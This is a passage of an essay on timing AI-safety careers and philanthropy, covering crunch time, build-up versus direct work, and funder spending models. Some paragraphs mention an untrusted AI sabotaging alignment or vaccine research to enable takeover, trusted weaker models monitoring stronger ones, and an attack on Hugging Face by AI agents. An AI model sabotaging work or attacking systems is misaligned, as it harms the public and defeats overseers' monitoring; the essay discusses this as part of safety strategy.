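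Even taken at face value, their estimates would not justify the two-year master's degree. If tlevin's multiplier of 3 covers only how much a person can lower the risk, dividing it by 1.29 or 1.54 to allow for the lower value of early futures leaves 2.3 or 1.9, still well above the break-even point of 1.2. The correction matters more for someone with a smaller multiplier. If she thinks she could lower the risk only 1.4 times as much before 2029 as afterward, either estimate would bring her below break-even, and the degree would be the better choice.

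### Different dates for different work

Forethought reaches separate conclusions for direct work against a takeover, for funding, and for work on what comes after.

People who already know the field and can start work immediately on preventing an AI takeover should probably plan for early dates. If AI R&D is automated by 2027, the scarce resource will be skilled people, and those who need no training will be especially valuable.

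Funders should focus on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well in a year or two, because new organisations take time to hire and train staff. A later arrival would also probably mean slower progress afterwards, leaving a longer period in which AI systems are as capable as human researchers and still under control. Funders could then pay for as many AI researchers as they could afford, all equally skilled, without recruiting anyone.

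People who want to improve the future after humanity has avoided a takeover should plan for later dates still, such as 2045. Their work matters only if there is no takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely with more time. If the chance of avoiding one were 60% for 2027 and 90% for 2045, the same improvement in $V$ would be worth one and a half times as much for 2045. Forethought expects later dates to be safer because more people will have worked on the problem and because progress may then be slower. Slower progress would help because many safety plans use weaker, trusted AI systems to watch over stronger ones, which works less well if each new system is far ahead of the last.

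This last conclusion is tentative. Today's models learn from human writing and may be easier to train to respect human values than whatever replaces them. If so, an early arrival might be safer than it looks. Taylor and MacAskill are also unsure whether people could improve $V$ more on late dates or on early ones, partly because the AI safety community's ties to the leading developers may weaken over time.

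Greenblatt considers the focus on better futures the most convincing argument against his view. It requires that a large share of all work should go toward improving the future after takeover is avoided, and that this work has more leverage when aimed at later dates. He currently accepts neither claim, though he is very uncertain. He and Forethought otherwise agree on a good deal, including that a skilled safety researcher should work on the early dates.

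### Ord's case for keeping slow projects

In his essay arguing for wide distributions, Ord says that people working to make AI go well are unsure of the date, so as a group they should do some work that brings results soon and some that takes many years. He strongly recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk already do so much of this that they may be betting on an early date instead of insuring against one. In an interview recorded in July (Wiblin, 2026), Ord said he still expects that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

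Slow projects include founding a research field, writing a book, completing a PhD and rising through a large organisation. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later, it has more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates they have done thousands of times as much good as he would have done alone. Judged on its first three years, the project might have looked like a poor use of time.

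Ord estimates that it takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish a book and for readers to act on it. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once thought it was too late to write another book about AI risk, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

The calculation treats early and late arrivals as equally important. Ord recognises that direct work may be worth more now because so few people do it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Tlevin's multiplier shows by how much. If early arrivals count three times as much, they make up

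$$\frac{0.2 \times 3}{0.2 \times 3 + 0.8} \approx 43\%$$

of the total, and the book keeps about 57% of its value instead of 80%. To be the better choice, it would then have to do about 1.75 times as much good in the late cases as a quick project that helps in every case. Without the multiplier, 1.25 times as much would be enough.

Many slow projects could still meet this higher standard, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best about half the time once they account for AI timelines. He concludes that the AI safety community probably undervalues such work.

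One reader of the essay disputed this, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon. The reader inferred that the field was preparing less for early dates than Ord thought. Both may be right about different parts of the field. Alignment researchers could be planning for 2028 while people who study the rights of digital minds plan for 2045.

Planning for late dates also changes which policies make sense. Ord's example is American limits on chip exports, which were meant to slow China down. If AI arrives soon, they may well work. But by 2035, Chinese firms would have had 13 years to build the chip industry that the limits gave them a reason to build, and they might be ahead. He therefore advises people who take late dates seriously to rely less on today's leaders and companies, and to avoid claims that would cost them their credibility if nothing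 dramatic happened for ten years.

Some kinds of work are worth more when done early, for reasons that have little to do with forecasts. In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that detailed technical work often benefits from waiting, because people see problems more clearly when they are near. But choosing a direction, learning skills and recruiting others make later work more effective, and some projects have steps that can only be done one after another. He recommended more of this preparatory work over the following decade, which has now passed. His 2026 advice to keep some slow projects going is therefore a bet that another decade may be available.

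### One person's share

Even if the field needs a mixture, each person need not divide her own time in the same proportions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an engineer at an AI company can do 6 units of useful work a year for an early arrival or 2 for a late one, while a university student can do 1 or 4. If both split their time equally, they do 3.5 units for the early case and 3 for the late one. If the engineer works only on the early case and the student only on the late one, they do 6 and 4, so the field gets more of both when they specialise.

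Delaney recommends that people focus on different dates even if they agree on every probability. He thinks staff at the leading AI companies and officials in key government jobs should concentrate on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones. Forethought gives examples of work that fits each. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most useful if AI comes soon. Supporting candidates for state office makes more sense if they have time to reach higher positions. Building a community of AI safety researchers in China also suits later dates, because it would take years and would matter more if China later takes the lead.

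People with no strong advantage in either early or late work can reasonably choose work that is useful whether the crunch comes early or late. Delaney thinks US government policy matters on nearly all timelines, whereas policy in China and in middle-sized powers matters mainly if AI takes longer. The policy student's choice then depends more on how soon she can start than on which date she picks.

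Her decision should also depend on what other people are doing. If 80% of the field prepared for early dates and the ideal were 60%, the next person to join should lean towards late dates, even if she thinks early ones matter more overall. Nobody seems to have counted how many people are preparing for each, though Delaney suggests this as a subject for research. tlevin is not sure that the field's present division is far from the one DIAL implies, while Ord suspects that the field has too few slow projects.

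General advice can overshoot if nobody counts how many people are working on urgent and slow projects. If a thousand people read that the field neglects slow projects and half of them switch, the shortage may become a surplus, and people might not notice for years. Funders and career advisers are better placed to prevent this because they see many people's plans. An adviser who has just sent ten people into urgent policy jobs can encourage the next to finish her PhD.

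## Choosing between building up and acting now in a career

Career advisers weigh influence now against influence later when they send one person into an urgent policy job and another back to her PhD. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser mostly favoured influence later, because there was so little agreement on which policies would help.

### Muehlhauser's advice

He told readers to choose jobs and projects largely for the skills and contacts they would gain and for what they would learn about the work and themselves. One good option was to build credibility, "both deserved and perceived", over many years of dedicated service. A trusted official can later help to get good ideas adopted. In the meantime, she learns what incentives and limits her colleagues work under, which helps her judge whether an idea is good.

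Most of the specific routes he named lead into government. He linked to guides on American AI policy, working in Congress and careers in the EU, and he recommended a fellowship that Open Philanthropy ran for people new to technology policy. He wished for similar guides to influential roles outside American and European governments and think tanks, but had none to recommend. Those roles include jobs at the AI companies, which made every decision to pause in 2026.

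He also suggested recruiting and training other longtermists, which is easier from a post with the authority to hire. He thought people who wanted to research which goals were worth pursuing should usually first study many subjects, talk to veterans of the field, and work in a government or a leading AI lab, ideally both. Otherwise, they could take on a narrow question chosen by someone with that experience. He called this advice tentative and hoped some readers would do something quite different.

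The same advice is riskier now. If a post takes six years to reach, someone who started in mid-2021 will reach it in mid-2027, but someone who starts in January 2027 won't reach it until 2033.

### A practitioner's objection

A commenter who had helped governments with long-term decisions disputed that good nearer goals are so hard to find. The commenter had seen almost none of the usual planning work, such as listing possible goals or rehearsing scenarios, and several research organisations had confirmed that nobody was doing it. The commenter had also found useful goals fairly easy to identify. One was to equip the people with influence over AI to make good decisions if a crunch time comes. That goal leads to specific policies, such as clarifying who is responsible when armed forces buy AI systems. If goals like these are sound, each year spent only on preparing gives up progress that could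 have been made toward them.

Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work privately over the years, but it had usually failed to persuade anyone who didn't already lean towards its conclusions. Even making governments smarter about AI lacked general support. Some critics worried more that it wouldn't matter much than that it would do harm. The practitioner answered that, besides being smart, officials need good incentives and room to act.

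Muehlhauser's reply is stronger for a funder than for an individual. A foundation has to compare better procurement rules with everything else it could pay for, so "probably useful but not decisive" may be a reason not to fund them. An official who already works on procurement can improve the rules with little extra effort, and earn some of the credibility that Muehlhauser wanted people to build. The choice between preparing and acting is hardest when preparing means leaving useful work, as a full-time degree usually does.

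### When direct effects matter more

Crunch time can be defined as the period when aiming for direct effects becomes relatively more important than "P2B", a term for improving one's ability to act later. This definition probably comes from *Replacement for PONR concept*, published on LessWrong in September 2022. Hadshar quotes it with approval in a footnote, and thinks the idea of crunch time could be useful as a signal to switch from P2B to aiming for direct effects.

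Kokotajlo warned in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the point of no return (PONR) might come years before any AI system is in charge, so slow career plans could produce results too late. People can use the newer definition to decide when to change what they are doing, whereas the PONR marks only when it is too late.

*P₂B*, the LessWrong post that introduced the term (short for "Plan to P₂B Better"), argues that most good plans involve steps that make later plans better. A planner can improve her knowledge and skills, gain better options through money or position, or recruit more people who share her goal. Muehlhauser's advice to learn, rise and recruit covers all three.

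The definition can be turned into a rule of thumb. A year spent entirely on building up costs a person whatever she would have achieved that year, and makes her more effective in every year that follows. If a year of training would make a newcomer 50% more effective, and the important decisions are spread evenly, she should train as long as more than two years of decisions will remain afterwards. A veteran who would gain only 5% should train only if more than 20 years will remain. If this year's decisions are five times as important as those of a typical later year, the newcomer needs more than ten remaining years instead of two. (The percentages are invented.)

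So on this definition, crunch time starts earlier for the veteran than for the newcomer, even if they agree about everything happening in AI. Muehlhauser's definition gives both the same date, because it depends only on when the important decisions are made.

### Ord on early and late work

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord's 2014 article recommending preparatory work before specialised research, gives an example of how early research can be wasted. A researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then learn that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway.

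Ord thought learning was worth doing early only if the skills last and take little effort to keep up. Recruitment can grow exponentially for a while, and he thought an early hour spent on it could well produce a hundred hours of work later. But he warned that a movement that grew too fast might change its core values or collapse. He was least sure about work that must be done in a fixed order, since the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

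Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or attracts mainstream scientists to it, but only because such research improves later efforts.

When he wrote, the median expert in a survey of 174 gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. He therefore expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away, and thought the best career advice might shift over that time from recruitment and choosing a direction, to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialised technical work. His median for transformative AI is now 2038, about 12 years away, and he told Wiblin in July that he couldn't rule out it arriving within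 nine months, though he thought that less likely. By his reasoning, specialised work should now take a much larger share of effort than in 2014.

### A role that takes six years to reach

How long the period of important decisions lasts can matter as much to a slow career as when it starts. In an invented example, a woman sets out in January 2027 for a senior government post that takes six years to reach, so she gets there in January 2033 and stays. She gives the period a 30% chance of starting in January 2028, 40% in January 2032 and 30% in January 2040.

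| Period starts | Chance | Share of it she spends in the role, if it lasts 2 years | Share, if it lasts 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 30% | 0% | 37.5% |
| January 2032 | 40% | 50% | 87.5% |
| January 2040 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 50% | About 76% |

Lengthening the period from two years to eight raises the average by 26 points. Keeping it at two years but moving all three start dates two years later raises the average by 20 points, to 70%. A policy that slowed AI down during the period would therefore make careers people have already begun more valuable, even if it didn't delay the start.

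She could compare this with a more junior post that takes three years to reach. She would then be in the role for an average of 70% of a two-year period, or about 93% of an eight-year one. The senior post is the better choice only if it gives her at least 1.4 times as much influence for the two-year period, or about 1.2 times as much for the eight-year one. Many senior posts would easily give her that much.

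The example overstates the value of the slow route by treating every year of the period as equally important. If half the importance of an eight-year period falls in its first two years, the average for the senior post drops from 76% to about 68%. But the example also leaves out any useful work she does on the way up, which makes the slow route look worse than it is.

### A student, an official and an engineer

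80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, now emphasizes speed more than Muehlhauser did. Its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) encouraged readers to consider shortening the time before their work has an impact, whatever their cause. It said that most of the very best opportunities were now in AI, but it didn't tell everyone to work on AI.

In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios: AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, they don't manage it until the early 2030s, or progress stalls, perhaps for decades. People in a position to help now can concentrate on the first. He thinks young people should generally plan for somewhat later dates, because a student who has just started college might not graduate before AI research is automated in the first scenario, and someone who has spent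 ten years rising through government may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd suggests that people ask when their own impact will peak instead of when AGI will arrive. He told 80,000 Hours that the best year is when a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling leverage of work on AI. Strictly, the best year is when the product of the two is largest, which happens when ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage is falling.

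Whether the student should build up first depends on where she falls in Todd's range. Tlevin's guesses, used in the master's-degree example to give early work more weight, imply that leverage falls ninefold between the years before 2029 and those after 2036. She would therefore barely gain by waiting if ten years in government made her ten times as able to help, but would have about eleven times the impact if they made her a hundred times as able. Both sets of numbers are guesses, but they suggest that the slow route is worth taking only if she has good reason to expect her ability to help to rise unusually steeply.

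She also has faster options than a ten-year climb. Todd says people can move into policy or communications jobs within a couple of months, even with no background in AI, and that organisations working on these problems are often short of managers, accountants and recruiters. A student a year from graduating could reasonably finish her degree, then take such a job and see how quickly her responsibilities grow, building up her career while having some direct effect.

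Todd says that people who took up AI around 2015 or 2016, when 80,000 Hours first suggested it was a good time to do so, are now often senior in research teams, governments and non-profits. He almost wishes he had done the same instead of building the effective altruism community. His account is encouraging about entering the field early and rising within it, although he is less likely to have heard from people who tried and left.

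The mid-career official already has much of what the student is trying to get. She should first check whether decisions about AI pass through her office, and ask for a transfer if they don't. After that, the practitioner's goals suit her, since she may be able to settle who is responsible for an AI system her ministry buys, or hire people who understand such systems.

She might still gain from a short absence. If she took a two-year posting elsewhere from January 2027, she would be back for an average of 85% of a two-year crunch time, using the same start dates as before. The posting would be worthwhile if it made her at least 18% more influential afterwards. If an early crunch time counts three times as much, as in tlevin's numbers, the gain in influence she would need rises to 39%. A posting to the office that writes the rules might give her that much, but a general management course probably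 wouldn't.

An engineer at an AI company has the weakest case for waiting, because her power to object will shrink as AI takes over more of the research. If that power fell by 20% a year, a promotion that took three years would have to nearly double it just to offset the decline. She could instead move now to a team that monitors AI agents, or help write the rules on when staff must pause a training run.

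She could also take her knowledge to an outside evaluator or a government, where fewer people have it. Muehlhauser's advice to gain experience of both governments and AI labs supports this, but she would lose access to internal decisions and might not get it back. An engineer who can already change how her company handles safety has more to lose by leaving than one whose objections have no effect.

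### How building up goes wrong

People can go on preparing forever, because each promotion offers more influence than the last and so gives them a reason to wait for the next one. The rule of thumb doesn't prevent this if the expected date keeps moving later. Someone who gains 10% a year from preparing and always believes 15 years of decisions remain will never switch to direct work.

*P₂B* considers this danger manageable, since realistic planners can watch for chances to act directly while they prepare. It also warns that means often turn into ends, as when someone who wanted money for a purpose comes to want only money. In the comments, a researcher admitted to "powering up" with textbooks when unsure what to work on. A person can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her switch to acting directly, such as a date, a bill in her legislature or a particular kind of job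 offer.

Burning out early is the opposite mistake. Suppose someone starts working at an emergency pace in January 2027 and can keep it up for only two years. In the example with three start dates, she would be at full strength for an average of 15% of a two-year crunch time, and there is a 70% chance that she would be exhausted before it began. A pace she could sustain for ten years would serve her better unless she had strong evidence that crunch time had already started.

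Even well-rested people may find crunch time hard to bear. In the discussion of *How do we prepare for final crunch time*, one participant suggested describing how failure would feel to people who had worked to prevent it, so that they could prepare emotionally. The participant had dropped the idea as too depressing, but then wondered whether it might help after all.

A person can also reach the role she wanted and find that others now make the decisions, as happened at the Commerce Department with November's chip rule. If the senior government post has a 60% chance of still mattering when she arrives, the 76% in the example falls to 46%, and the 50% falls to 30%.

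Kokotajlo describes how a role could lose its value even if its formal powers stayed the same. AI could become so profitable that nobody has the political support to slow it down, or AI-driven persuasion could leave governments too divided to take the risk seriously. In either case, an official might get the post she had aimed for but find that nobody would listen to her.

Ord's preference for general-purpose resources helps here, because people can take skills, money and contacts to wherever the decisions are made. Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, and later became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her general policy experience was still useful after she moved to AI. But general skills don't help if the point of no return has passed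 everywhere.

Finally, the institution may change the person. Someone who spends ten years earning her colleagues' trust also absorbs their sense of what is reasonable. Muehlhauser hoped for some of this change, since he wanted people to learn what governments and companies can do, but his post doesn't discuss its downside. Learning that a proposal is impractical can feel much the same as ceasing to care about the problem it was meant to solve.

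*P₂B* treats guarding against "value drift", a gradual change in what someone is trying to achieve, as part of planning well. Before taking the job, an official could write down which policies she hopes to support and what she would resign over, then ask a friend outside government to review the list with her every year. If her answers change, she may simply have learned something, but she will have to explain the change to someone whose career doesn't depend on her colleagues' approval.

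## Money and preparations for the period

A foundation loses less by waiting than a person does, because its money earns a return in the meantime and can go to whichever problem turns out to matter. At the time of Cotra's interview with 80,000 Hours, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to people's salaries. She thought AI might outperform most of those people within a few years, and that the foundation should then spend most of the money on AI labour, either by paying companies for access to their models or by renting chips. In the boldest version of this plan, the foundation keeps billions of dollars ready and spends them very quickly once AI begins to speed up AI research.

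The AI systems would work on protection. They could help make the next generation of AI trustworthy, fix security holes in power grids before attackers find them, detect and treat new diseases, and look for policies that opposing groups can accept. Cotra would pay for AI labour in any of these fields as soon as it was useful. She focuses on the start of an intelligence explosion because time would be short then, and because AI that is good at AI research could also help fill gaps in its own skills.

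### What the plan needs

The plan needs a usable period of at least six months to a year, and getting started will take some of that time. A foundation that takes four months to approve a project loses a third of a 12-month period and two-thirds of a six-month one. Money can't speed up everything. Cotra points out that a hard theoretical problem may require several insights in a row. A hundred AI systems can search for the next insight together, but they can't start on the fourth until one has found the third. Even if AI had drafted an excellent treaty, American and Chinese officials would still have to meet and agree to it.

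AI must also be good at protective work, and it learns fastest where someone can check the result quickly. Code either runs or fails, and a reader needs only an afternoon to judge a plan for making protective equipment. It is much harder to train AI to manage the thousands of people who carry out the plan. Cotra expects AI to help first with safety research that resembles ordinary machine-learning work, and later with moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design.

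She suggested that funders should consider moving their technical grants toward mathematics if AI became very good at it. A year later, Zvi reported in *AI #189* that OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of computing each on its "Pro" level of service. Proofs may therefore already be cheap enough to buy in bulk, but someone still has to work out which theorems would make a real AI system safer.

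People must also be able to trust the AI's work. Wiblin suggested that this problem is worst for alignment research, where a hostile AI would be helping to fix itself. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that wanted to be able to threaten people with a disease would also have reason to do bad work on vaccines, and one that wanted to hide its aims would have reason to sabotage tools that help people think clearly. Checking everything would slow the work down, but too little checking could give the AI a chance to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic that monitoring and other controls can get useful work out of early systems that nobody fully trusts.

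The need to check AI work also limits how much AI labour a funder can use. Open Philanthropy had about 45 people working on AI at the time of the interview. If each could supervise ten AI researchers (an invented figure), the foundation could use only 450, even if it could afford 50,000.

Finally, the foundation needs a company willing to sell it access to the best models at a price it can afford. Cotra expects this to be possible at first, because the leading companies are closely matched and need the revenue, but she is much less sure about later. If AI keeps speeding up each company's progress, a small lead can grow into a large one, and the leader may prefer to keep its best model to itself. It might also charge a very high price, since chips used to serve customers can't be used to train the next model.

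### Hedges and conflicts of interest

A funder can protect itself against rising computing prices by owning assets that gain value as those prices rise. Cotra's most direct suggestion is to buy chips, rent them to businesses in normal times and take them back for protective work during crunch time. The funder would still need a deal with an AI company to run the latest models on them. Holding shares in Nvidia or other listed companies that profit from AI is simpler, but it also carries risks unrelated to computing prices, such as a sudden change of chief executive. *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* credits Tamay Besiroglu with the idea of a futures market in computing power, which could let a funder fix a price years ahead.

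These hedges pay off when AI accelerates, so they leave a funder poorer if AI slows down. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, with 60% in AI shares, and supports a safety law that would cut the price of those shares by 20%. If the law passes, the foundation loses $120 million it could have given away. Even honest staff may find the arguments against the law a little more persuasive than they should.

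Groups that investigate AI companies could also come to owe their budgets partly to those companies' success. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, and Redwood later helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of funding for such work depended on the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI.

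Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donors, moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to América TeVé's *El debut bursátil récord de Anthropic impulsa una ola filantrópica*. This addresses private gain, but a nonprofit with a large stake in one company still has more to give when that company does well. In Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Taylor discuss why rich donors should consider letting other people direct much of their giving. Independent managers could sell the shares, but they would lose the hedge. A funder that wants to keep the hedge could at least hold chips instead of stakes in the companies its grantees examine, and publish what it owns.

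Too much of the money for AI safety may already depend on the fortunes of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that several of the largest safety funders would lose heavily too. One commenter passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Another thought the loss might not matter much, because money for AI safety is worth less if AI has stalled. That argument is more reassuring about money reserved for AI labour than about research groups that would have to lay off their staff all at once.

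### Whether to hold the money or spend it

Suppose a foundation has $100 million, which it expects to grow to $200 million in four years. It sees a 50% chance that the best models will be for sale then, and it expects computing to cost three times as much. If the models are for sale, the $200 million will buy as much computing as $67 million buys today. Given the 50% chance that they aren't, the expected value of waiting is about $33 million of computing at today's prices. Waiting is therefore better than spending the $100 million now only if a dollar spent on AI labour, at today's computing prices, would achieve more than three times as much as a dollar spent now.

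More generally, if money grows by a factor of $G$, computing prices rise by a factor of $c$, and $p$ is the chance that the models are for sale, AI labour has to be better than today's spending by a factor of more than

$$\frac{c}{pG} = \frac{3}{0.5 \times 2} = 3$$

Each row after the first in this table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | How many times as much AI labour must achieve per dollar |
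|---|---|
| Original example | 3 |
| 80% chance that the best models are for sale | 1.9 |
| 20% chance that they are for sale | 7.5 |
| The money grows to $400 million | 1.5 |
| The money shrinks to $50 million | 12 |
| Computing costs the same as today | 1 |
| Computing costs ten times as much | 10 |
| If the models aren't for sale, each dollar still does a quarter as much good as today | 2.25 |
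| Work done now is worth 50% more because later researchers build on it | 4.5 |

With a perfect hedge, the money would grow as fast as computing prices, so the foundation would have $300 million and the break-even factor would fall to 2. Only a better chance of access could lower it further, so a deal that guaranteed access could be worth more than a clever investment.

Rapidly falling AI prices are only weak evidence that AI labour will reach the factor of three. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the price of matching one 2022 model's performance on a standard test fell about 500-fold in less than three years. That figure tracks the price of a fixed level of skill, and it is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do the protective work that people do now. The 50% in the example also covers only access. If each of Cotra's four conditions had a 70% chance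 of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all four holding would be only 24%, and AI labour would have to achieve more than six times as much per dollar.

### How fast the models say to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a fuller model of the choice. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. In its simplest form, the model is

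$$\dot M = rM - x, \qquad \dot R = x^{\eta}, \qquad U = \int_0^\infty \frac{p(t)}{1+e^{-l(R(t)-R_0)}}\,dt$$

The funder's money $M$ earns a return $r$ and falls by the amount spent, $x$. Spending adds to the stock of safety research $R$, with diminishing returns because $\eta$ is below 1. The chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve, as in Delaney's argument about which dates to work on, so extra research helps most when $R$ is near $R_0$. The constant $l$ sets the curve's steepness. The integral $U$ is the average chance of success over the possible AGI arrival dates, weighted by their probabilities $p(t)$.

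The full model adds influence over AI developers, which loses half its value about every 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses for the other inputs, the funder should spend roughly these shares of its money each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
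| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending at the time was no more than 3% a year. They found that the best schedule was about 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year for a problem of medium difficulty and a median AGI date of 2030, but less than 2% better for a hard problem and a median of 2050. Spending too slowly is therefore a serious mistake mainly for people who expect AGI early.

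The model's roughly 40 inputs are shaky, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some. To estimate how fast donors' money was growing, Cook and Corlouer included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed weeks after they published. Without his fortune, growth since 2015 drops from about 20% a year to about 6%. They had tested growth of 5%, which lowered the best spending rate but left it above what donors were spending. They think the model's biggest weakness is probably that it leaves out research by people the funder doesn't pay.

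One version comes close to Cotra's plan. It includes a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is a known, short time away, after which the funder can spend some of its remaining money. Compared with having no alarm, being able to spend 10% of the money over six months improved the result by 36%, and being able to spend 20% over a year improved it by 56%. Surprisingly, expecting an alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, possibly because last-minute money does more good when earlier research has brought success close.

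Their assumption of diminishing returns is a reason not to save the whole budget for one burst. They set $\eta$ at 0.3 for research, so spending four years' budget in a single year produces $4^{0.3} \approx 1.5$ years' worth of research instead of four. Returns may diminish less with AI labour, because funders can copy AI researchers instead of recruiting people. But insights would still have to come in sequence, and humans would still have to check the work.

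*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents an earlier model that never recommended spending more than 5% a year, even for early AGI, though its author says the model isn't correct. The gap between 5% and 35% matters less to a funder who wants to spend some money now and save some for later. With no investment returns, an endowment that spends 10% a year still has 66% of its money after four years, while one that spends 35% a year has only 18%. A funder who is confident of an early date and follows Cook and Corlouer will therefore have little left to spend on AI labour if AI comes later than expected.

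*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers during the period. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the modelled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Taking some from capability research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they suggest that putting resources into safety early is worthwhile even if the period is short. The policy also poses a problem for Cotra's plan, because a foundation that buys AI labour is a customer. A company that followed the policy might cut off the foundation's protective work along with other customers' work, unless the two had agreed on an exception.

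### What has to start early

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against funding only work that makes advanced AI trustworthy and leaving all other problems for that AI to solve later. Some problems will arrive before AI that is both trustworthy and able to solve them, and reforms of slow-moving institutions, like power-sharing agreements, have to begin before the explosion. Forethought similarly argues that postponing some of the work aimed at late dates has downsides.

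Cotra's test is to ask what AI will be worst at when the time comes, and to do that now. Physical stockpiles are her clearest example. Suppose a country needs 100 million respirators and its factories can make 20 million a year. A buyer who starts five years ahead gets all of them, while one who starts when AI makes the threat acute gets 20 million in the first year, whatever the price. (These numbers are invented.)

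Cotra thinks an idea like a US–China treaty to slow AI down also takes years to become familiar enough for officials to consider it in a crisis. Such a treaty would need a way to check that both sides comply, which may be impossible if nobody knows where the AI chips are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes in his newsletter, argues that countries should soon start tracking chips because delay will make it harder.

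Governments need practice using AI. Cotra worries that red tape will leave regulators far behind the companies they regulate, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing such obstacles now. It also proposes spreading data centres across democratic countries, building AI tools for better collective decisions, and starting to design laws for digital minds and for property in space. Funders can help with the shortage of skilled officials. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that nonprofits can train people regulators may later hire.

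ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has almost no money, although the country has 539 billionaires. The obstacle is partly legal, because charities must register with the government and the law puts their work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A foreign donor who offered a billion dollars during crunch time would find very few independent groups able to take it.

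Funders also have to prepare themselves. At Open Philanthropy, a grant usually started with a fairly junior employee convincing a manager, who then had to convince someone more senior, through as many as four layers. Cotra doubts that this process could produce a decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labour. Wiblin suggested that leaders might hesitate for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm, which Cotra found entirely plausible.

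Cotra had seen the foundation move faster once, after FTX collapsed in 2022 and FTX's own charitable foundation left hundreds of people without grants it had promised them. She had never made a grant before, but she made about 50 in roughly six weeks and couldn't examine any of them closely. She later spent months on a programme she designed with great care, which gave out $25 million for tests of AI agents. Both approaches are useful, but a funder needs to choose in advance which decisions to make slowly.

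It would help to write plans for particular events, as Hadshar suggests. A foundation might plan for a leading company ceasing to sell its best model, the price of computing doubling, or outside evaluators reporting that AI does most AI research. Each plan would name the person who can approve spending, the spending limit, the supplier and the people who will check the work. The board could debate these plans calmly, years before it had to act. Cotra also suggests that funders repeatedly test whether AI can do their grantees' work, and track what share of their spending goes on AI labour. A funder that expects crunch time in six years probably won't be ready if that share isn't rising.

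### What funders have done so far

Coefficient Giving has chosen to spend faster. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and that by early September it had already given more than twice as much as in all of 2025. The total includes global health and animal welfare as well as AI. In 2025 it was already paying for AI subscriptions and computing credits for many of its grantees. On a smaller scale, the grantmaker SFF has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect each other, according to Zvi.

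Much larger sums are on the way. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic has since listed at a value of $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund.

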